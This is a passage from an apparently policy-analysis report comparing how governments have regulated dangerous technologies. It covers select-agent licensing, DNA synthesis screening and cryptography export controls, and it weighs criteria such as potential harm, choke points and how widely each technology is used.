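The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. Its "registration" is a specific license, because officials review each applicant and can refuse. The applicant must list the agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and the people who will have access. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which usually lasts three years and covers only the work described in it. A laboratory that wants to add an agent or change its research aims has to apply again. The program approved 960 amendments of various kinds in 2024.

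Each person needs separate approval, which also lasts three years. The FBI searches its records for anything that would disqualify the applicant under the PATRIOT Act. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

The list includes viruses such as Ebola and smallpox, toxins such as ricin, and agricultural diseases such as foot-and-mouth. The agencies must review it at least every two years. At first they applied the same controls to every agent, though some were far more dangerous than others. A 2010 executive order told them to identify the agents most likely to cause mass casualties or severe economic damage if misused. Laboratories that hold these "Tier 1" agents, which include anthrax, smallpox and Ebola, need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and ongoing staff assessments. In January 2025 the agencies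 removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, from the list. Laboratories had registered these with the CDC more often than any other agents.

The program exempts some ordinary medical and research work. A hospital laboratory may identify a listed microbe in a patient's sample without registering if it reports the finding and destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory. The program received 1,484 reports of identified agents in 2024. Small amounts of toxin are also exempt, but no quantity of a listed living microbe is small enough to be exempt, because it can multiply.

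The rules also exempt dead microbes, which is safe only if the sender has killed them. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax spores for about a decade. Staff believed radiation had killed the spores, which went to nearly 200 laboratories. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

The Federal Select Agent Program covered 230 organizations and 8,902 cleared people at the end of 2024. It has shrunk considerably since the end of 2012, when, according to Morse, it covered more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and its latest summary lists 164 final inspection reports in 2025. Laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases in 2024. Releases include any exposure of a worker, and none caused illness.

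Registration can be slow. Of the seven new organizations approved in 2024, one had applied in 2019 and another in 2022, although some of that time may have gone into preparing the laboratories.

### What the rules cost research

The best-known attempt to measure how much the 2002 law hindered research is a 2010 study by M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the law. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list. They excluded papers that the rules would not affect, such as review articles, then counted papers, authors, institutions and grant money. They also interviewed researchers by telephone.

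The number of papers rose markedly after 2002 and more institutions took part, so the rules did not drive scientists away overall. Many of the new authors soon left, however, and each paper cost far more than before. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* gives the figures for anthrax, and Morse gives those for all three organisms. The last two columns of the table are derived from these figures.

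| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | — |

Dias and colleagues described a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on select agents. Part of this increase would probably have happened anyway, since research on *Klebsiella*, an unlisted microbe, also became more expensive.

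Even the smaller figures in the last column probably overstate the effect of the rules. The government greatly increased biodefense spending after the attacks, and papers appear years after the grants that fund them, so a sudden increase in funding lowers the ratio for a while. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research. Testing a vaccine on monkeys in a high-containment laboratory, for example, is expensive and may produce only one paper.

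Still, the rules clearly burden research. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. Researchers Dias interviewed complained of paperwork and slow transfers, especially to foreign partners. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. That survey probably missed many scientists who had left the field because of the rules.

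The benefits are harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and the only confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers was a package that a shipping company had destroyed. This record is weaker evidence than it would be for plutonium, where an inspector may notice that some is missing. A thief can take a speck of bacteria and grow more, leaving the original vial looking the same as before.

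### The authorized insider

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Investigators traced the attack to a flask of spores he was responsible for, and he had helped the FBI with the case. He died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but not conclusive.

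If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, a stricter rule about who could buy anthrax would not have prevented them. Ivins had the spores, the equipment and the training because his job was to develop vaccines. The 2002 background checks might not have stopped him either. He had no criminal record, and he continued to work with anthrax for several years after the checks began. Such checks find only people who are already on an official list, so they miss anyone who has never been caught or who becomes dangerous later.

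The number of license holders therefore matters as well as the quality of the checks. Suppose one cleared person in 10,000 would misuse a pathogen. Among 8,902 people, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (0.9999)^8,902 ≈ 59 percent.

With 1,000 people, the chance would be about 10 percent. The one in 10,000 figure is only an assumption, but the calculation shows a problem with the American response to the letters. While Congress was restricting access, the new biodefense money was drawing more institutions and scientists into anthrax research.

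The Tier 1 rules are meant to address this by requiring laboratories to train staff to recognize and report suspicious behavior, assess people before and during their access, and limit entry outside working hours. Ivins had spent unusually long evenings alone in his laboratory shortly before the mailings. Coworkers might not report a respected colleague for that, since scientists often work late.

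After 2001, Germany relied on older safety laws instead of passing a new biosecurity law. One of these, an act of 1900, required scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens to have suitable training and a state license. This sort of license is good at excluding incompetent people, but it would not have excluded Ivins, who was an expert.

### When DNA can be ordered as text

Licensing possession of an organism works best when people can get the organism only from another license holder. The smallpox virus comes closest to meeting this condition, because it no longer exists in nature and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep it. But in 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland. In January 2024 the Federal Register (2024) published a proposal to require reports of such discoveries.

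Many other listed agents live in soil or animals. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, microbiologists whose criticism Morse discusses, pointed out that a person with some training could isolate these agents without getting them from a laboratory. The license therefore offers less protection and may create a false sense of security.

DNA synthesis weakens the license further. A gene is a sequence of four chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T. A scientist can send the sequence to a company as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it back. Most orders are for harmless work, such as making an enzyme or a diagnostic test. But in 2002 scientists showed that they could make poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) treats this as the point when the potential for misuse became clear.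 Governments could no longer assume that locking up every known sample of a virus would keep it out of reach. This matters less for bacteria, whose genomes are far longer and much harder to turn into a living cell.

According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the American rules cover genetic material, including synthetic DNA, that can produce a listed virus or the toxic form of a listed toxin. They do not cover shorter "sequences of concern," which are pieces of DNA or RNA linked to a pathogen's ability to cause harm. A list of names is also hard to apply to organisms that scientists have altered, because officials must decide how much change makes a new organism. The agencies have dealt with one case by listing certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19.

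### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from relatively few companies, so these suppliers are well placed to control access to dangerous sequences. Software compares each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee considers whether the sequence is dangerous, since harmless microbes share many genes with their harmful relatives. The company also checks that the customer is genuine and has a good reason for the order. A vaccine laboratory may therefore receive a sequence that the company would refuse to sell to a stranger. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), also recommends verifying the final recipient and keeping records of transfers.

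Screening resembles a mixture of general and specific licenses. Most orders go through without individual attention, and only the few that raise concern get a slow review. Unlike licensing, screening leaves the decision to an employee of the company selling the DNA, and the company earns money only if the sale goes ahead.

Companies began voluntarily screening synthetic DNA orders in the mid-2000s. The health department issued guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023, but no company had to follow it. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which life scientists with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order of May 5, 2025, on the safety of biological research told agencies to revise or replace this framework.

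The replacement came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes the main changes. Suppliers to federally funded scientists must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. NIST will now test how well suppliers screen, whereas the 2024 framework relied largely on their own assurances. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

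The new policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. These machines could move the choke point, much as the centrifuge did when it allowed countries to enrich uranium without a plant half a mile long. A machine must block any job that verified screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Like the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, the policy does not bind people who take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to private buyers can save money by skipping screening, which puts more careful competitors at a disadvantage. This helps explain why major DNA manufacturers want a law that covers everyone. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter that leaders of such companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind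 and Microsoft AI signed in June.

Samuel Insull also asked for regulation of his own industry, and got protection from competitors along with it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry capture of the regulator among the risks. That risk seems smaller for DNA synthesis as long as any company that passes the tests may sell DNA. It would grow if testing became so expensive that only large companies could afford it.

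Congress has not yet passed a law requiring gene synthesis companies to screen orders. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and to have NIST test screening software on AI-designed sequences too.

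Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the European Union. Foreign suppliers are a serious problem for any national rule because DNA is easy to mail. Hopkins thinks American law could spread screening abroad, since foreign companies would have to comply in order to sell in the United States. This would have much less effect on companies that serve only their home market.

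*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that, by 2030, more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines that make it will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers will recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. This matters because a delay of a few days on every order would affect thousands of laboratories that never work with a pathogen.

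### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The federal government also uses its grants to control experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The government paused funding for some such experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a special review before funding. The May 2025 order suspended funding again for the most dangerous work until a new policy was ready. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as saying that the resulting policy treats some categories of research as "too risky to pursue" and holds scientists, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks. A privately funded laboratory can avoid grant conditions,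 but if it works with a listed organism it must still follow the select agent rules, which require advance approval for certain experiments, such as giving a listed microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat the infection.

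## Cryptography

Cryptography is the study of how to make and break encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks use encryption to protect payments, and phones use it to protect private messages.

Americans have never needed a license to use encryption within the United States, but until 1996 the government licensed most exports of strong encryption under the same rules as missiles and tanks. It dropped most of these controls in 2000. By then companies needed strong encryption to do business online, and people in other countries could already get it without American help.

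### Keys and key length

A key is a large number, and engineers measure its length in bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. A three-bit key has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible values, so a thief needs at most eight guesses. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. If the cipher, or method of scrambling, has no other weakness, an attacker must try the keys one by one. For a key of n bits, trying them all takes

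time = 2ⁿ / keys tried per second.

For centuries, the sender and receiver of an encrypted message had to agree on a secret key in advance. An embassy could send the key by courier, but an online shop cannot do that for a million customers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution, public-key cryptography, in which each person has two keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which its owner never shares, can unlock it. The shop can therefore publish a single key for all its customers.

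Until then, the most advanced work in the United States had largely belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Diffie and Hellman had no access to secret research. Mathematicians working for British intelligence had found the same idea a few years earlier, but secrecy kept it from the public only until Diffie and Hellman published it. The British agency did not reveal its earlier discovery until 1997.

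### Why encryption counted as a weapon

In the Second World War, Allied codebreakers read German naval messages and used them to steer convoys away from submarines. After the war, almost all buyers of encryption machines were soldiers, diplomats or spies. In 1954 the United States put encryption on its Munitions List, which names the weapons and military equipment that need an export license.

Encryption is an unusual weapon because it cannot injure anyone. The government mainly feared that the NSA would lose the ability to read foreign messages. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, says the export controls were meant to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies had to show officials a product before exporting it.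 Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose much of their access and were trying to delay the loss.

The rules also covered technical knowledge. Explaining a cipher to a foreign student in Boston could count as an export, because the student might take the knowledge home. In 1977 an NSA employee, acting unofficially, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that a planned conference talk related to public-key cryptography might break the export laws. Hellman and his colleagues consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead with the talk.

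The NSA then tried softer methods, which the National Research Council also describes. From 1980, cryptographers could voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication, and over the next 16 years it asked for only a few changes. The NSA also offered to take over the National Science Foundation's funding of cryptography. This would have given it the kind of power over cryptographers that the NIH had over biologists, but the White House decided that both agencies should continue to pay for the research.

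Meanwhile, another part of the government was helping encryption spread. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on IBM's work, for federal agencies and private companies. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, but the standard cut it to 56 bits. Critics suspected the NSA of weakening the cipher so that the agency could read messages encrypted with it. The shorter key did weaken DES, but some of the NSA's other changes protected it against an attack that few outsiders knew about. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES.

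### The license regime and PGP

Until 1983, every export of encryption needed its own license from the State Department. The government then began exempting products that posed little threat to its eavesdropping. For example, banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and products that only checked a user's identity came under the Commerce Department's more lenient rules.

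In 1992 the government agreed with software publishers that mass-market programs could also move to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction if they used certain ciphers with 40-bit keys. To check a program, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, and the program qualified if it returned the correct encrypted text. This arrangement worked much like a general license. Stronger products still needed a specific license, though American companies could usually get one for their own overseas offices.

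These rules were designed for exporters that were companies with something to sell. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone with a personal computer encrypt messages with a 128-bit key. He gave it away, and it was soon on the internet and in use abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether he had exported a munition without a license. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

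By then, PGP's supporters had found a way around the rules. Officials had ruled in 1994 that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could leave the country without a license, but that a diskette with the same programs needed one. A reader abroad could type in the programs or scan the pages. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The distinction had some logic, because a disk is quicker to use than a book, but once one person had typed in or scanned a program, they could share it with others.

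### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. The government worried that such phones would become popular and make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Each chip had its own built-in key, and under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the suspect's calls.

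Almost all the written comments that the government received opposed Clipper, but in February 1994 it adopted the chip as a voluntary standard. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data from which police could recover the call's key. With it came a 16-bit checksum, which the receiving chip used to confirm that the block was genuine. There are only 65,536 possible checksums, so a user could submit random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The conversation would then be well encrypted, but police could not recover its key from the block.

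A delay of 42 minutes was impractical for most telephone calls, and engineers could have fixed the flaw with a longer checksum. The larger problem was that nobody had to buy Clipper, and it sold poorly outside the government. Criminals could choose another phone, and foreign customers had little reason to want one whose keys the American government held. Escrow would have been effective only with a ban on other strong encryption, which the White House did not propose.

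### The 1996 report and the end of most licensing

The National Research Council's committee had 16 members, including former officials, and 13 of the 16 received classified briefings. Defenders of the controls had often said that critics would agree with them if they knew what the intelligence agencies knew, but the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without classified information.

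The committee wanted the government to encourage the widespread use of cryptography to protect businesses and individuals. Its report recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the country, and that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated." It advised against promoting key escrow aggressively but supported pilot projects. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the committee warned foreign competitors would meet the demand for strong products if American companies could not.

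In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, a smaller concession than it looked. For items on the Munitions List, the State Department could take as long as it liked, refuse a license on general grounds of national interest and ignore whether foreign companies sold the same thing. The Commerce Department normally had to decide within 120 days, needed specific grounds for refusal and had to consider foreign availability. Clinton's order suspended the foreign availability rule for encryption, which removed one of the main benefits of the move. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in, by the end of 1998, a way for the authorities to recover keys.

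The government abandoned the recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export products with keys of any length to most countries, usually after a single technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code on the internet without a review, as long as they told the government where it was posted. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped this notice requirement for code that used standard cryptography. Some controls remain, including those on military encryption and on exports to embargoed countries.

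### A limit that computers overtook

A 40-bit limit is easy to write into a rule and easy to check, but its effect depends on the speed of computers, which was rising quickly. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit DES key with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long it would take to try every key of a given length, assuming the same speed for other ciphers.

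| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁰ years |

An attacker has to try half of the possible keys, on average, to find the right one. The foundation found it in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of them.

The officials who chose 40-bit keys wanted foreigners to use encryption that the NSA could break, and they could defend this as long as thieves could not break it too. The NSA's advantage was disappearing by August 1995, when a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 ordinary computers to break a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days. A fixed key length could not preserve the NSA's advantage, because computers kept getting cheaper for everyone.

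Raising the limit helped only for a while. If computers double in speed every 18 months, each extra bit delays an attacker by 18 months, so moving from 40 to 56 bits gains 24 years. But those 24 years start when an attacker could first break 40-bit keys, and well-funded attackers could do that long before 1995. The National Research Council's committee recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export because it considered DES good enough for most businesses. The foundation's machine broke DES two years later. Two months after that, in September 1998, the White House announced that companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery.

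Lotus, a software company, tried a compromise in 1996. The export version of its Notes program had a 64-bit key, but it encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could read them, leaving the agency only 40 to guess. At the speed of the 1998 machine, the NSA could try every possibility in 12 seconds, while anyone without the NSA's key would need up to six and a half years. The scheme preserved the NSA's advantage better than a plain 40-bit limit, but anyone who stole the agency's key would gain the same advantage over every user of the export version.

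### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote a cipher called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper on it along with the source code. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a license. He sued in 1995, arguing that these requirements violated the First Amendment.

In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech. She reasoned that programmers read and write it to express ideas, even though a computer can also run it. In later rulings she found the State Department's licensing rules unconstitutional, and then the Commerce Department's. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. It held that the rules were a prior restraint, because Bernstein needed permission before he could publish, and that they gave officials almost unlimited discretion without a firm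 deadline or adequate review by a court. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for making a computer work.

The appeals court limited its decision to encryption source code. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it did not rule on object code, the version that computers run and few people can read. It also left open whether Congress could pass a narrower licensing law with deadlines and prompt court review. That September, the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision. The government then loosened the rules, and in 2003 a judge dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech but that national security might still justify restricting it.

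No final ruling decided the constitutional question, just as none had in the *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb. Bernstein's lawsuit can explain only part of the relaxation of export controls, though his supporters often credit him with ending them. The White House announced the main relaxation in September 1999, four months after he won on appeal, so it is plausible that the lawsuit contributed. But the government went much further than the decision required by also letting companies export finished products, which the judges had not considered.

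### Other reasons the controls collapsed

Companies had complained for years that customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. There was probably less competition than the total suggests, since many of the products were weak or obscure, but customers needed only a few good ones. In Australia, for example, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote a free encryption library in the 1990s that programmers around the world used to secure websites. It later became OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries.

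The United States tried to bring other suppliers under similar rules. In December 1998, it and 32 other countries agreed to control mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits, but the agreement was not legally binding and exempted software that anyone could freely copy. France had gone further than the United States by restricting the domestic use of strong encryption, but in 1999 it decided to lift those restrictions, partly to help electronic commerce.

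Commerce also brought encryption to new users. Online shoppers, unlike diplomats, could not wait months for a licensed machine, and they might be in a different country from the shop. Netscape responded to the export rules by offering two versions of its browser, an American one with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys. Software companies, banks and online retailers all had reason to want one strong version they could use everywhere, and they had far more political influence than cryptographers.

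Even without this pressure, the government would have struggled to find a choke point. Unlike plutonium, encryption needs only a computer and instructions that anyone can copy for free. In the 1990s, protesters wore T-shirts printed with a working program, only a few lines long, for RSA, a public-key cipher published in 1977. Vermeer, who found that effective regimes rely mainly on physical controls, advises caution about applying the encryption model to AI.

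### What the controls achieved and what they cost

The intelligence agencies' best argument is that controls can work without stopping a determined user. An agency that collects millions of messages gains a great deal if most people use weak encryption or none, even if a few careful people use PGP. On this view, the government could not keep ciphers off the internet, but it could influence what was sold by the few American companies whose software came with most computers.

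The history of web browsers supports this argument. Netscape's version with strong encryption was hard enough to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the weak international one. The rules therefore weakened encryption for Americans who had a legal right to the strong version. They probably also delayed strong encryption in ordinary products abroad by several years.

The amount of intelligence gained from this delay is secret. Some of the delay before 2000 would have happened even without licensing, since adoption was also slow afterward. Most web pages remained unencrypted until around 2017, partly because website owners had to pay for certificates and set up encryption themselves. Encrypted pages became the majority only after free certificates and pressure from browser makers had made encryption easier.

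Weak encryption also stayed in software after the rules requiring it had ended. Export versions of web software had used RSA keys of at most 512 bits. RSA keys have to be longer than the keys in the table because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key. After 2000, many programmers left the old "export-grade" setting in their software to keep it working with old browsers.

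In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that used the export-grade encryption setting. When a browser contacts a website, the two agree on which encryption to use. An attacker who controlled the connection, for example in a café, could change the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The website would reply with a 512-bit key, and a flaw in several popular browsers made them accept it. The attacker could break the key with about $100 of rented computing and then read or alter the traffic. Because many sites reused the same key for long periods, breaking it once could expose many visitors.

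When the researchers scanned encrypted websites with valid certificates, more than a third still accepted export-grade keys. The NSA's own public site was vulnerable too. Two months later, another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman method for agreeing on a key. Programmers shared the blame, since the law had stopped requiring export-grade settings 15 years earlier. But the settings would not have existed without the law, and the officials who wrote it had no plan for removing them.

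### Disputes over access to encrypted messages

Governments now argue less about exporting encryption than about reading encrypted data. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient have the keys. A court can order the company to hand over a suspect's messages, but the company cannot read them.

Britain has tried to make a company keep its ability to read users' data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection stores the encryption keys for online backups on users' devices, so Apple cannot open the backups. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Apple withdrew the feature from British users that February. In August the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the Financial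 Times reported that Britain had issued a new order. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard a dispute about the secrecy, set out this history in their ruling.

On November 19, 2026, judges stated that the British government had given Apple a secret encryption notice, after the government had refused to say whether one existed, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson compared the power to issue such notices to a judge's power to authorize access to a suspect's home. The comparison works for the search of one person's account, but a search warrant does not weaken everyone else's security, whereas Apple apparently removed a protection from all its British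 users to comply with the notice.

In the European Union, the dispute is about scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order companies to search for it, even in encrypted messages. Since a company cannot read encrypted messages in transit, it would have to check them on the sender's or recipient's phone. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the disagreement over this technique. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection group, says that software for matching known images is effective and protects privacy, while a group of security researchers argued in 2021 that checking every device would amount to bulk interception.

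Supporters of scanning have so far lost the argument over encrypted messages. Temporary rules that let companies scan voluntarily expired on April 3, 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension. EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that the EU restored the rules in July and extended them until April 2028. Parliament had amended them to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. France accepted the text but called the exclusion too broad in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026).

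By December 1, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, but they still disagreed about other messages and were due to meet again on December 8. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament wanted to allow scanning only of particular suspects, with a judge's permission, and that the Commission and the member states opposed this. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning.

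The US government has begun to recommend end-to-end encryption, the kind its police find hardest to deal with. In 2024 officials disclosed that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telephone companies and stolen call records. The hackers reportedly also reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, which a 1994 law requires the companies to be able to carry out. That December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. The FBI joined it in advising the public to encrypt messages, but continued to ask companies for a way to read them with a court order.

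## The criteria that decided the historical cases

Governments still license plutonium and plague bacteria, but they leave electric current, most recombinant DNA work and encryption largely open. The two criteria that best separate the licensed technologies from the open ones are how much harm one person or group could do with the technology and how many people have an ordinary use for it. A choke point matters more to whether a license works than to whether a government imposes one.

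The table compares the five cases on nine criteria. The entries compress long histories, and several of them changed over time.

| Criterion | Electricity | Nuclear materials | Recombinant DNA | Dangerous pathogens | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What governments did | No license for use | Specific licenses above small amounts | Grant conditions, mostly relaxed by 1982 | Specific licenses | No license at home; most export licenses ended in 2000 |
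| Worst harm one actor can do | A burned city block | A destroyed city | A feared epidemic; little danger found in ordinary accidents | An epidemic | Hidden crimes, lost intelligence |
| Concentration of hazard | Low | Very high | Low | Medium | Very low |
| Choke point | Street mains | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Federal grants | Culture collections, DNA suppliers | A few software companies |
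| Verifiability | Good | Good for declared material | Fair | Poor | Good for products, poor for copies |
| Foreign availability and substitutes | Unimportant, since harm is local | Few suppliers | Many capable laboratories | Soil, animals, foreign collections | Hundreds of foreign products |
| Value of wide use | Very high | Low for weapons material | High | Low outside research | Very high |
| Does diffusion spread protection? | Somewhat; bulbs replaced open flames | No | Somewhat, through medicines | Little | Yes |
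| Can a release be undone? | Yes | Only if someone recovers the material | Not if the organism spreads | Rarely | No |
| Agreement on the risk | Divided | Broad | Broad concern in 1974, much less later | Fairly broad after 2001 | Divided |

### Which criteria separate the cases

A careless electrician can burn down a block. A group with stolen plutonium and the skill to use it could destroy a city, and a contagious virus could kill people on continents far from where it was released. Recombinant DNA moved toward the less dangerous end of this range as evidence about the K-12 strain of E. coli accumulated. The technique could still be used to make a weapon, but American law deals with that danger mainly by licensing listed organisms.

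Few people need plutonium or plague bacteria. The Select Agent Program covers so few organizations that officials can review each one slowly without inconveniencing the public. Harris's *Concluding Observations* compares nuclear, biological and information technology, and counts 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants against an estimated 15 billion internet-connected devices.

The size of a field also affects how practical it is to control knowledge. According to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the leading cryptology journal published about 20 papers a year and another 125 were presented at conferences, few enough for the NSA to read. The American Society for Microbiology published 6,000 a year in its own 11 journals, so reviewing those alone would have been about forty times as much work.

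The presence of a choke point does not distinguish the technologies that were licensed from those that were left open. The United States licensed encryption exports for decades without a good choke point. Cities had an excellent one for electricity, the mains under their streets, and used it mostly to control digging and prices. Verifiability does not distinguish them either. Inspectors can check wiring more easily than almost anything else in the table, yet people do not need a license to use electricity. Governments license both plutonium and pathogens, although the Arms Control Association's *Preventing the Misuse of Pathogens* points out that instruments can detect plutonium at a distance by its radiation, whereas no available technology could do this for a pathogen.

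Foreign availability helped end the controls on encryption, but pathogens still require licenses even though they also exist abroad and in the soil, probably because the substitutes differ in quality. A customer who bought foreign software with a 128-bit key got roughly what an American company would have sold. A terrorist who digs anthrax out of a field may get a weak strain, because natural strains vary widely in their ability to cause disease, while the Ames strain in a laboratory freezer is known to be deadly.

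Pathogen research and encryption both protect people, but they differ in who needs access to the technology. Patients can benefit from an anthrax vaccine without possessing anthrax, so licensing anthrax does them little harm. People who want the protection of encryption have to use it themselves, so licensing it would take that protection away.

Irreversibility matters only when the possible harm is also large. Governments let people publish ciphers even though nobody can recall a cipher once it is published.

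Agreement on the risk fits the pattern better, but it may partly result from the other criteria. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which published Harris's comparison, found general international agreement on restricting the technologies behind nuclear weapons, but none on restricting biology or information technology. After Hiroshima, people knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

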